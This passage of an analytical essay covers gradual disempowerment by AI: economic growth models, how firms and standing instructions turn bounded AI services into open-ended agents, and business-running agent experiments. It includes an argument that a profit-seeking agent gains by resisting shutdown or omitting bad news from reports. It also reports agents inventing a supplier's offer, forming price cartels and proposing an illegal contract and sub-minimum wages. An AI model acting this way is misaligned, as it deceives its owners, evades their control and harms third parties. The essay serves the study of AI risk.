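*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, defends the opposite view. If AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to the people who own it. If AIs do earn wages, those wages may fall to subsistence because firms can quickly build more computers and run more copies, much as Malthus expected population growth to hold down workers' pay. If AI wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Competition doesn't obviously push firms to let AIs own property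 either, since an owner can compete just as hard by letting AI run a business unsupervised and keeping the profits.

The notes concede that this defence protects only people who own capital, perhaps a very small group, unless governments share out the income. The notes rate scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what people want, as roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They also argue that people would have time to notice a gradual loss of power and respond with AI's help.

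The step about subsistence wages is weaker than it seems, because AIs that receive only subsistence can still use much of what they produce. For an AI, subsistence means electricity, hardware and repairs. If each AI needs one unit of output a year and produces one and a half, AIs use two thirds of their output. An accountant would record this as a running cost rather than income, but people still couldn't use those resources.

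The larger difficulty is that people can receive income without consuming it. If people own all the capital in the first version of the example, they receive an income of 38,110 in year 20, as the notes predict, but consume 100 of it. Ownership gives them the right to redirect the other 38,010, but it doesn't by itself keep the consumption share up.

The two sides rely on different assumptions about ownership and tax. Those who expect people to keep their economic power must assume that courts will enforce human titles to capital for as long as the machine economy grows. They must also assume that AIs will own little, or that governments will be able to tax what AIs earn and will spend the money on people. Kulveit and Duvenaud must assume that wages will collapse, that owners will be few or will lose practical control, and that governments won't make up the loss. They don't have to assume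 that AIs will own anything, because a firm with human shareholders can reinvest everything it earns.

### What growth models show about wages and ownership

The economist Anton Korinek was already asking in 2018 whether a working economy needs people at all. Economists usually treat people as agents, who absorb consumption and supply labour, and machines as objects, which absorb investment and supply capital services. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, described both in the same terms, as entities that absorb output, supply services and multiply. If *X*ʰ is what humans absorb and *X*ᵐ what machines absorb, then

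*X*ʰ + *X*ᵐ = *F*(*A*ʰ*L*ʰ, *A*ᵐ*L*ᵐ, *T*)

Here *L* is the labour of each group, *A* its productivity, and *T* a resource that nobody can reproduce, such as land. Reinvestment appears as the machines' share of output. If machines produce enough to maintain themselves, the equation can hold with no people in it, so Korinek concludes that an economy run by machines for machines is possible. Machines can absorb resources without being conscious. In his framework, unproductive machines compete with people for resources, while more productive ones also leave room for more people. People are in danger when *T* runs short, which is also when Duvenaud expects trouble.

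Korinek describes several ways machines could gain command over output. They could legally start with some property, or accumulate it by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also use superior intelligence or force outside the law. His equations show that such an economy could exist, but not how likely people are to let machines own property.

In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek says the theory of comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but not a wage that anyone could live on. He is answering the common argument that comparative advantage will always leave humans something to do.

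How far wages fall depends on how well capital can replace labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why the growth of capital hasn't ruined workers so far. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, the return on each hammer falls and wages rise. The paper cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States. It argues that once robots and computers can work without people, this effect stops and the share of income going to capital rises towards 100%.

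The timing is much less certain. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, separates questions that their essay runs together, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, and who actually pays a tax. Bond and Kremens (2023) derived a condition under which all national income would go to the owners of capital. A first calibration in the 2024 draft of their paper suggested that automation was too slow to meet it. That estimate reflects the pace of automation at the time, and a faster pace would change the answer.

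The share of output that people consume could fall even if people owned everything. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation almost all wealth would end up with those who save most and invest for the longest term. For example, suppose two families each own 500 units of capital earning 30% a year, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests half. Together they would consume 30% of output at first. After twenty years, the family that saves more would own 88% of the capital, and consumption would have fallen to 15% of output, although neither family had changed its habits. Ownership is also already concentrated. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for American public stock ownership above 0.9, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock.

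Workers also contribute savings, which help to pay for new machines. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it can destroy part of its own funding. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when the process can pay for itself. Their model has physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which does people's work but which owners can accumulate like capital. The breakaway surplus is

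*B* = *s*ᴷ*Y*ᴷ + *s*ᴬ*Y*ᴬ − *R*

where *Y*ᴷ and *Y*ᴬ are the incomes from capital and artificial labour, *s*ᴷ and *s*ᴬ are the fractions of those incomes that their owners save, and *R* is the cost of maintaining the machines and automating further tasks. When *B* is positive, automation can continue without any savings from workers.

Breakaway can happen well before machines do everything. If capital earns 40% of output, artificial labour 30% and human workers 30%, and the owners of capital and artificial labour save 60% of their income, their savings come to 42% of output. If continued automation costs 35% of output, they can pay for it alone, while workers still earn almost a third of all income. Edhan and Hellman also find that further automation can make owners even less dependent on workers' savings while lowering total output, because it shifts income from workers to the owners who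 finance the next step. The growth of artificial labour reduces human labour income if the two are close substitutes and raises it if they aren't, so breakaway doesn't always make workers poor. After breakaway, firms can keep expanding whether or not workers have anything to save.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask what happens if AI systems control their own earnings. In their model, wages keep a stable share of income in the long run if some essential tasks still need people. If AI can do every essential task, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, because these are now the scarce input. But if AIs keep what they earn and buy capital with it, the share of the economy that people own shrinks towards zero because the machine economy grows faster, even if the AIs respect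 every human property right. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality among people might even decline.

Taxes could reverse that result, but only if governments choose the right tax base. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the future into two stages. In the first, wages dwindle but people still consume most of what the economy makes, so a government can fund itself with consumption taxes. In the second, autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of output, and consumption taxes miss most of it. In year 20 of the first version of the example, a consumption tax would apply to 100 of 38,110 units.

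One proposal is to manage AI capital as a forester manages a wood, deciding each year how much to cut and how much to leave growing. In a simple version of the problem, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. In the example economy, where capital earns 30%, people would receive 40 units in year 0 and about 4,070 in year 20, a steady 13% of output. They would start with less than half the 100 units they receive in the two earlier versions but end with more than in either. A patient public might therefore choose a low consumption share. But the calculation assumes a government that can collect the tax and wants to spend it on its citizens.

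### What the limits on a service secure

In several of these accounts, AIs have property or aims of their own. Korinek's machines can accumulate wealth, and in the dual economy of Growiec and colleagues the AIs keep their earnings. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario, which its author offers as the best case for the other side, in which people gradually let AIs spend resources on projects that no human values. A bounded service can't do any of these things, because it has no use for resources beyond its task. If every AI system were a service, all final demand would come from people, firms or public bodies, and somebody would always have the legal authority to cancel an order.

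Bounded AI services don't limit the number of requests. The breakaway that Edhan and Hellman describe requires only that human owners save enough, and the concentration of wealth that Trammell and Patel describe requires only that some owners save more than others. Korinek and Lockwood worry about output that autonomous AIs absorb, but a company with human shareholders can absorb just as much by reinvesting all its profits, and a consumption tax would miss that output too. How much an economy reinvests, and whether people could reduce that amount if they wanted to, depend on who makes the requests, which for most reinvestment is a firm.

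## What changes when firms and governments make the requests

The typical user of AI is an individual, but most of the money comes from organisations. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August 2026 that business customers now supplied most of the company's revenue, up from about 40% at the start of the year. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, adds that business revenue grew by 32% in July and consumer revenue by 20%.

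Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, depends on organisations even more. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay per use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the business share at roughly 80%. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion. If businesses still supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue and just half of OpenAI's, they paid about $18.6 billion of the combined $27 billion, or 69%.

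A few of these organisations are large buyers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and that the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue over nine months. That averages about $1.7 billion each. Some big customers may build Claude into products for the public, so a person's request can still directly prompt a company's. The revenue figures don't show how often this happens.

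### How much work businesses hand over

Businesses mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests without anyone typing them. Anthropic's first data on this traffic, published in September 2025, showed patterns of automation in 77% of API use, compared with about half of conversations on its chat site. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025), these patterns often included "full task delegation".

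The 77% includes conversations in which the user still makes decisions, as well as full delegation. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. These conversations are either plain orders, such as "translate this document", or feedback loops, in which someone asks Claude to edit an email, reads the result and asks for a more casual version.

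The data also can't show whether anyone reviews the work. Anthropic (2026) explained in the January edition that it measures usage by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. A transcript ends when the model returns its answer, so it doesn't record whether an employee then checks that answer carefully or a program acts on it at once. The sample leans towards coding and office work. It covers only traffic that goes directly to Anthropic, so it leaves out businesses that reach Claude through another company's cloud service.

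How much people delegate depends partly on the product. The June report compares ordinary chat and Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, with Claude Code, a tool that works through long jobs. When the output is a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session has one human prompt. On a five-point scale of autonomy, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of that gap comes from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of task. Most of the gap remains when the model is the same. A firm can therefore reduce human involvement by changing its software, without waiting for a more capable model.

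### From a service to a saver

Suppose a packaging company is thinking of buying a second cardboard machine, and its purchasing department asks an AI service to compare three suppliers' quotes. The service ranks the quotes and stops. We can trace the request upwards to see who could still decide that the company doesn't need the machine.

A buyer in the purchasing department could reject the ranking or ask for a fourth quote. She might also know that the customer whose orders justify the machine is about to close. But she can use what she knows only if she has time to read what the service produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents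 wrote, so they built tools to monitor the agents instead.

People at Anthropic still made many of the decisions. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which describes the same research, reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This is good evidence of human involvement, but it also shows how much time a company could save by removing it. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them unusually heavily, so other companies may be far behind. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but less hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. At the packaging company, the experienced buyer might keep her job until she retires, and then nobody would replace her.

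Above the department, executives decide whether to expand, and the board approves large purchases. They could raise wages or pay a dividend instead of buying the machine. Richard Ngo argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out. An executive who stays but accepts every recommendation has in effect left the decision to whoever chose the software's goals.

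A pension fund owns 3% of the company. Its managers can vote against directors or press for a larger dividend. They can usually sell the shares too, unless the fund has promised to hold every company in an index. If the managers base their votes on software that predicts share prices, and the company's executives base their plans on the same kind of software, the fund will rarely object to anything, because its managers are checking the plans against the same measure the executives used to make them.

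The last link is a school cook who has $60,000 in this fund, which holds $300 billion. Her savings correspond to about six votes in every billion at the packaging company, and the fund's managers cast them for her. She can move her money, spend it sooner or vote for a party that would change pension law. She wants to be able to heat her house when she is eighty. To serve that goal, the fund seeks a high return, the company seeks growth to produce the return, and the department seeks a cardboard machine to produce the growth. If an AI adviser also picks her fund by its past returns, perhaps nobody has considered whether the world needs more cardboard, even though a person at every link has the right to refuse.

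The cook's money will eventually pay for human consumption, but other chains have no saver at the top. A university endowment may be meant to last forever, and a company may own shares in another company that invests in a third. Such owners can keep reinvesting without expecting to spend the proceeds on people by any particular date.

### The firm as the source of an open-ended goal

An agent needs a goal, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. People have all four in one body, but an organisation can get them from different places. A planning service can supply the plan without having any goal of its own. If *g* is the goal it receives and *s*ₜ is the situation at time *t*, the service returns an action:

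*a*ₜ = *π*(*g*, *s*ₜ)

The service *π* is bounded because it finishes when it returns the plan. It would plan equally well for a different goal *g*, such as lower emissions. The packaging company supplies *g*, along with money, staff and the legal right to sign contracts. It carries out the plan *a*ₜ, which produces a new situation *s*ₜ₊₁, and then asks for another plan. The formula sets no last value of *t*, and if *g* is "raise the value of the shares", no share price completes the goal either. The company and its services together therefore behave as an open-ended agent, though no AI system in the company is one.

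Companies behaved like this long before AI, with directors and managers doing the planning. But human planners have other goals too. A director may refuse to pollute the river her children swim in, fear prison, or want her weekends free. Economists often treat such motives as a cost to shareholders, because they keep managers from fully serving shareholders' interests. But these motives also limit how far a company pursues its goal. Safety researchers hope to build planning services without hidden motives, but such services would also remove this limit. Developers could add rules against lawbreaking or pollution, but these would only restrict the company's methods without setting a limit on its growth.

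Ngo expects the pressure for efficiency to consolidate narrow services into one system, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". By his account, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and thinks it more relevant than other threats. But as long as the goal belongs to the company and not to the AI system, people can change it without retraining anything. If company law allows it, a board could replace "maximise shareholder value" with "supply our region with boxes, employ 400 people and pay out the rest".

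### What company law requires and what owners can change

Many large American companies are Delaware corporations, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company as one. A Delaware corporation lasts forever unless its charter sets an end date, which is consistent with a firm having an open-ended goal. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty, and courts expect them to work for the stockholders' benefit. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure that Craigslist's founders had justified by their wish to put the website's community ahead of profit.

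The law is much less strict about ordinary business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors who act in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest. No court would order the packaging company to buy its second machine. The board can raise wages or give to a local school if it can connect the expense to the company's long-term interests. It has a strict duty to get the best price mainly when it sells control of the company. British law similarly requires directors to promote the company's success for its members while considering employees, the community and the environment.

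Working for shareholders does not require growth either. A company that pays out all its profits can serve them as well as one that reinvests everything, and they may prefer the cash. Company law therefore gives directors a general aim but lets them decide how much to reinvest. Investors and competitors put more pressure on that decision than the courts do.

Owners can also change a company's aim. They elect directors, and together with the board they can amend the charter or dissolve the company. They can also turn it into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and CNA reports that it must weigh investors' returns against developing AI for humanity's benefit. Few people may hold this power. After Anthropic's share sale, a majority of its seven founders will direct 50.1% of the votes on key matters, so ordinary shareholders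 will have little chance of outvoting them.

Delaware also requires every director to be human. Directors may rely in good faith on reports from officers and outside experts, but legislators wrote that rule with human experts in mind. So at least one person must stay at the top of every company, but the law doesn't require that person ever to disagree with the software. People can replace the default open-ended goal, but they are less likely to do so if they would lose the business as a result.

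### The production web, step by step

Critch's production web describes what happens when every company faces that problem at once. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he tells several versions of the story to show that the order of events matters little. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In the original version, automated firms abandon slow human-run banks for digital currencies, while in a third version the banks automate themselves to keep the business. All the versions end the same way because each involves competition to produce more.

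Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Stopping one member may even be harder than persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else. Similarly, if the packaging company's board refused to automate, its customers could buy boxes from a faster rival. The refusal would cost shareholders money and leave total production about the same.

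Contracts can also make it hard for one company to stop. CNA reports that Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, including at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $114.5 billion to Google. Both are also among its largest shareholders. Many of these agreements don't allow cancellation, or they require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. They show how firms that finance and supply one another can commit themselves to years of expansion, though this isn't a production web, because people negotiated the agreements and outside customers supply the revenue.

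The steps of Critch's story need different kinds of AI:

| Step in the story | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Software recommends more profitable decisions | Bounded services |
| Software manages staff and writes code | Services, and a firm that keeps assigning new tasks |
| Firms that don't automate fall behind | Competition between firms |
| Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another | Services that negotiate and place orders for firms that aim to grow |
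| Regulators lose track of the firms | Services that work faster than auditors can |
| Boards can't tell whom their firms serve | Services, if boards no longer review decisions |
| Nobody can stop the firms | Open-ended agents, or people in control who refuse to stop |
| Production continues while farmland, water and oxygen run out | Open-ended agents, or owners and governments who can't agree on a limit |

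The fourth version needs open-ended agents from the start. In it, developers release software organisations that look for deals on their own and keep a cut of the profit. These organisations soon buy computing power to improve their bargaining, run anonymous news sites to influence companies, and give away houses to win public support. Nobody asked for these projects, and a bounded service would have no reason to start them.

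The last two steps are the hardest to explain with services alone. Shareholders need food and air, so a system that really worked for them would warn them and stop when they told it to. Boards may have given up regular reviews because the reviews slowed their companies down, even though each board wished that all the others would slow down too. But a system that refuses to return resources when its owners ask for them is no longer a faithful service. If it obeys them, the owners can still use the profits as they like, and they have a strong reason to agree on a limit before the oxygen runs out. Governments would have the same reason, and they have the power to enforce a limit.

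Competition would also take a long time to push out owners who consume some of their income. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, with everyone earning the same return. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share has fallen by only about 30%. Such an owner could afford to keep many people comfortable. The danger would be greater if firms that ignored people could also operate faster, because then their returns would differ too.

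Human extinction in this story therefore depends on AI systems that don't serve their owners, or on an extreme failure of cooperation. But bounded services and ordinary companies could be enough to produce the middle of the story, an economy in which goods are cheap, most trade is between automated firms, and boards approve what they no longer understand. Regulators might not object, because, as Critch points out, American antitrust policy judges harm by its effect on consumers, who would be getting plentiful goods at very low prices. In his third version, countries that impose stricter rules fall behind those that don't, and most of them give in.

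### Governments as requesters

Governments can request things that no customer could pay for. A health ministry might order an AI service to read every chest scan in the country, and an education ministry might order a tutor for each child. Both services are human consumption, and they could keep the consumption share from falling if wages fell. But governments can also order weapons or surveillance, and they have open-ended goals, such as economic growth or staying ahead of a rival country.

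Citizens influence these choices mainly by voting, but they also have influence because governments depend on their work. A government funded by taxes on workers' wages and spending loses money when people fall ill, leave school early or go on strike. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, ministers would have more reason to listen to those companies and less reason to worry about everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the same concern.

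Political scientists have long studied a similar problem in countries that depend on oil revenue. According to the theory of the rentier state, a government with oil money can tax its people lightly, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies and pay for a strong police force. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil and mineral exports tended to be less democratic.

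Other researchers dispute that the oil caused this. A country with a weak government may fail to develop other industries and so depend on oil, which means the weakness could come first. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and compared each country with its own past. They found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that a harmful effect does appear after about 1980. By then many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and begun to collect far more of the profits.

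If Andersen and Ross are right, much depends on who controls the income. An AI industry that paid most of its profits to a ruler would resemble a nationalised oil company. If the profits went to private shareholders instead, the state might be too weak to tax the industry. Established institutions also seem to matter. Norway was a stable democracy before it found North Sea oil and remained one. Since 1982 Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, which gives every voter a direct interest in how the state manages the money.

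The comparison may understate the danger, because even the richest oil state needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order or join a protest. AI services could do much of their work, including collecting taxes and watching opponents. A government that could fund itself and enforce its decisions without its citizens would depend on them only through elections and courts.

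## How standing instructions turn a service into an agent

Firms and governments usually want things more than once. A copy shop that runs out of paper in March will run out again in April, so its owner may prefer to save time by giving an AI service one standing instruction for all future orders, instead of deciding each time whether to buy more. The program is the same, but it now buys paper in months when nobody has asked for any.

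### Five limits on a request

Suppose the owner first writes, "Order 50 boxes of paper from our usual supplier by Friday, for at most $1,500." This request has a completion test, since anyone can check whether the supplier has accepted an order for 50 boxes. It also has a deadline and a budget. It permits a fixed set of actions, in this case placing an order with one supplier. Finally, it gives the service no power to renew the request or to issue further requests, such as hiring a second AI service to hunt for cheaper paper. The owner can remove these five limits one at a time:

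| Instruction | Limit removed | What the owner no longer decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Order 50 boxes of paper from our usual supplier by Friday, for at most $1,500" | None | |
| "Keep paper in stock until the end of December, for at most $6,000" | Completion test | Whether and when to place each order |
| "Keep paper in stock, for at most $1,500 a month" | Deadline | Whether the shop should go on buying paper |
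| "Manage supplies within this budget" | Fixed set of actions | What the shop buys, and from whom |
| "Keep the shop profitable" | Fixed budget | How much the shop spends |
| "Keep the shop profitable and reinvest the surplus" | No renewal or further requests | How large the business grows, and what it does |

No single order completes an instruction to keep paper in stock, because paper that is there on Monday can be gone by Thursday. The service might count the boxes every evening and order 50 more whenever fewer than ten remain. The owner would have approved most of these orders anyway. She loses something only in unusual months, such as when she plans to close in August or has heard that a big customer is about to stop printing.

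The third instruction has no end date, so it continues until she cancels it, even if she falls ill or forgets it exists. Its budget limits monthly spending but not the total, which could reach $90,000 in five years. An instruction can also remain in force after the wishes behind it have changed. If there is a 3% chance each month that her wishes change and she doesn't tell the service, the chance that the instruction still matches them after five years is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%.

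Under the fourth instruction the service chooses its own steps, so it is an agent, although the monthly budget still bounds it. It may conclude that the shop would save money with a more efficient printer and sign a three-year lease on one, which commits the owner to payments long after the current month.

The fifth instruction lets the budget grow with the shop's success. If the shop earns 20% a year on its capital and reinvests everything, a surplus of $10,000 in the first year becomes about $52,000 in the tenth. The owner gets none of this surplus to live on until she changes the instruction. The sixth instruction lets the system spend the money on a second shop, on other AI services or on its own computing. The system is now an open-ended agent with the kind of goal that many firms already have.

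She can still cancel any of these instructions. Stopping the paper orders takes one message, but stopping the last system might mean ending leases, dismissing staff and tracking down contracts with other services she has never heard of.

### Why a lasting goal makes resources and survival useful

AI safety researchers worry about instrumental subgoals, aims that help a system achieve almost any other goal, such as getting more money or staying switched on. Drexler takes his list of these subgoals from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 named self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a narrow goal can lead to a vast subgoal. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the example of a machine that has to play the best possible game of chess. It could do this by turning everything within reach into chess-playing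 hardware.

The copy shop shows why it matters how long a goal lasts. Suppose an agent earns the shop *v* dollars a month, and each month there is a probability *p* that the owner switches it off. The total it can expect to earn is

*v* + *v*(1 − *p*) + *v*(1 − *p*)² + … = *v*/*p*

If an agent makes $1,000 a month and has a 2% chance of being shut down each month, its expected total profit is $50,000. Halving that chance to 1% would double the total to $100,000. An agent that planned to maximise total profit would gain from spending up to $50,000 to halve the chance of shutdown. It might make itself hard to replace, or leave bad news out of its reports. It would have this incentive even if it didn't fear shutdown, as long as its goal reached far enough into the future. An order for 50 boxes takes only a few minutes, so an AI handling just that order would gain almost nothing by avoiding shutdown.

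In section 19 of his report, Drexler argues that many people have stretched Bostrom's point too far. Bostrom wrote that a wide range of goals lead to these subgoals, not that all goals do, and he meant goals that concern the future. A translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, so gathering resources would be wasted effort. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler points out that if this is true, a superintelligent system can have a small, short-lived goal. He adds that the work of running services, such as consulting users, supplying resources, checking quality and installing upgrades, also divides into tasks that end.

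This reply works well for the first instruction in the table, but for the later ones much depends on how the system carries them out. A program that counts boxes every evening and orders more when there are fewer than ten could run for twenty years without any reason to resist shutdown, because its rule refers only to today's count. A system that searches for the best way to keep the shop supplied over the coming years has a reason to hold a cash reserve, tie suppliers to long contracts and stay in operation. The owner might have given both the same instruction. A standing instruction is therefore most dangerous when the system following it also plans far ahead.

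Drexler grants that Bostrom's subgoals will appear in an economy of services as a whole. He calls them "tropisms", a word for the way plants grow towards light. Users scrap software that doesn't help them, so the software that survives is good at avoiding being scrapped. Competition improves technology, and services acquire resources by selling something. He argues that it would be a mistake to attribute these tendencies to a superintelligent will, since an economy, like an ecosystem, has none. This answers the fear of a single AI with plans of its own, but an economy without a will could still decouple from human demand if many owners gave instructions like the last one in the table and left them in force.

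### When the best plan is to use the AI as an agent

Drexler's reply suggests that a system with a bounded task has no use for becoming an agent. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents*, a short post about systems that only recommend plans, gives a reason to doubt this. If the shop owner asks such a system for the best plan to cut her supply costs over the next year, the plan has to be realistic and use only the resources she has, such as money, staff time and business contacts. A good plan puts each resource to its best use. Her resources include the AI system itself, which may be better than any employee at comparing prices. The best plan may therefore be to put the system in charge of purchasing, and this plan gets better as the system becomes more capable. The plan might not mention the change. It could have the owner consult the system so often that she ends up following its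 advice on everything.

A commenter objected that people can tell a tool to do one finite task and stop, and that a tool that created a lasting agent would be disobeying that order. Armstrong answered that a tool can obey by suggesting a plan and stopping, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. Another commenter wanted him to define when a tool becomes an agent before speculating about how tools might fail. Armstrong replied that he could construct a simple case in which his argument holds, but that nobody yet knew how far such a case applied to real systems.

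His argument applies mainly to goals that need attention over time. A person who wants one letter translated has nothing left to manage afterwards. The shop owner could also tell the system to leave itself out of the plan, though that plan would probably cost her more. The argument doesn't require the system to deceive anyone. Even if the plan were honest and saved her money, following it would still move her from the first instruction in the table to the fourth. One commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

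Some people will ask for an open-ended agent from the start. Drexler warns of such "money-maximizers" in section 14.8, and in section 18 he describes one that is trained by trial and error, has internet access, and has the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to bring the price down.

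### AI agents in charge of small businesses

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instruction as "Your task is to generate profits", which is close to the fifth instruction in the table. The agent could search the web, write to wholesalers, keep notes, change prices and exchange messages with customers. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, played the wholesaler.

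The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. After one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. The agent had an open-ended goal but did not pursue it very hard, and Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please customers.

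Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and new instructions made it research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent still could not make payments, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

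The experimenters also gave the shop an AI chief executive to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money despite its chief executive. This is one small case, but it suggests that a second AI system may be a poor substitute for human review.

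Some of the agents' plans went well beyond selling snacks. They prepared to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent offered an employee a job as a guard at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. A member of staff stepped in both times. Neither action was part of the agents' duties, but their goal of making a profit ruled out very little.

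Andon Labs has run similar tests elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents made all the business decisions and people restocked the machines on request. The company had begun with a simulation called Vending-Bench, which tests whether an agent can keep making sensible decisions over a long period. In the second version, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent manages stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees for a simulated year, and its score is the average over five runs. Futurism reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500.

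As the scores rose, the company's founders began to worry about how the agents made their money. Petersson (2026) reported in a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, that competing agents had formed price cartels and that one had invented a rival supplier's offer to get a better price, though nobody had told them to do either. The model Claude Fable found a way to profit by making another operator depend on a supply chain that Fable controlled. This resembles the resource-seeking on Bostrom's list, and it arose from an ordinary instruction to run a business. But the agents may behave differently when they can tell a test is a simulation. In one run, Fable considered refusing a refund because the customer wasn't real.

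Later results show similar conduct. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), which relays another outlet's report, describes a simulated year in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

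Andon Labs has also given agents a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations to run. The shop and café agents worked out that they needed staff, so they advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired some of them. Most of these businesses were doing badly when Petersson spoke. The café's first agent accepted a request for a 99% discount. Its successor defended the opening hours on the grounds that the café made no sales outside them, although the café was closed at those times. The radio stations spent money almost as soon as it came in. Even so, Andon Labs had moved on to the café because it now considered vending machines too easy, about a year after they had been a serious challenge.

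The newest test, *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), has an agent run a simulated software business for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, using 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. It has to infer from cancellations, complaints and sales how satisfied customers are and what they would pay. Every simulated week the system clears the agent's history, leaving only the original instructions and a file of the agent's own notes. A language model can therefore carry out a mandate that lasts more than a year without keeping its full history.

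Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. Only three models finished their best run with more than the original $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Each of the three also went bankrupt in at least one run, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in two. A set of fixed rules with no language model ended with $15.8 million. The comparison favours the rules somewhat, because the researchers tried many versions of them and reported the best, while each model had three attempts. But the result again shows that a system can follow a long-lived instruction without planning ahead.

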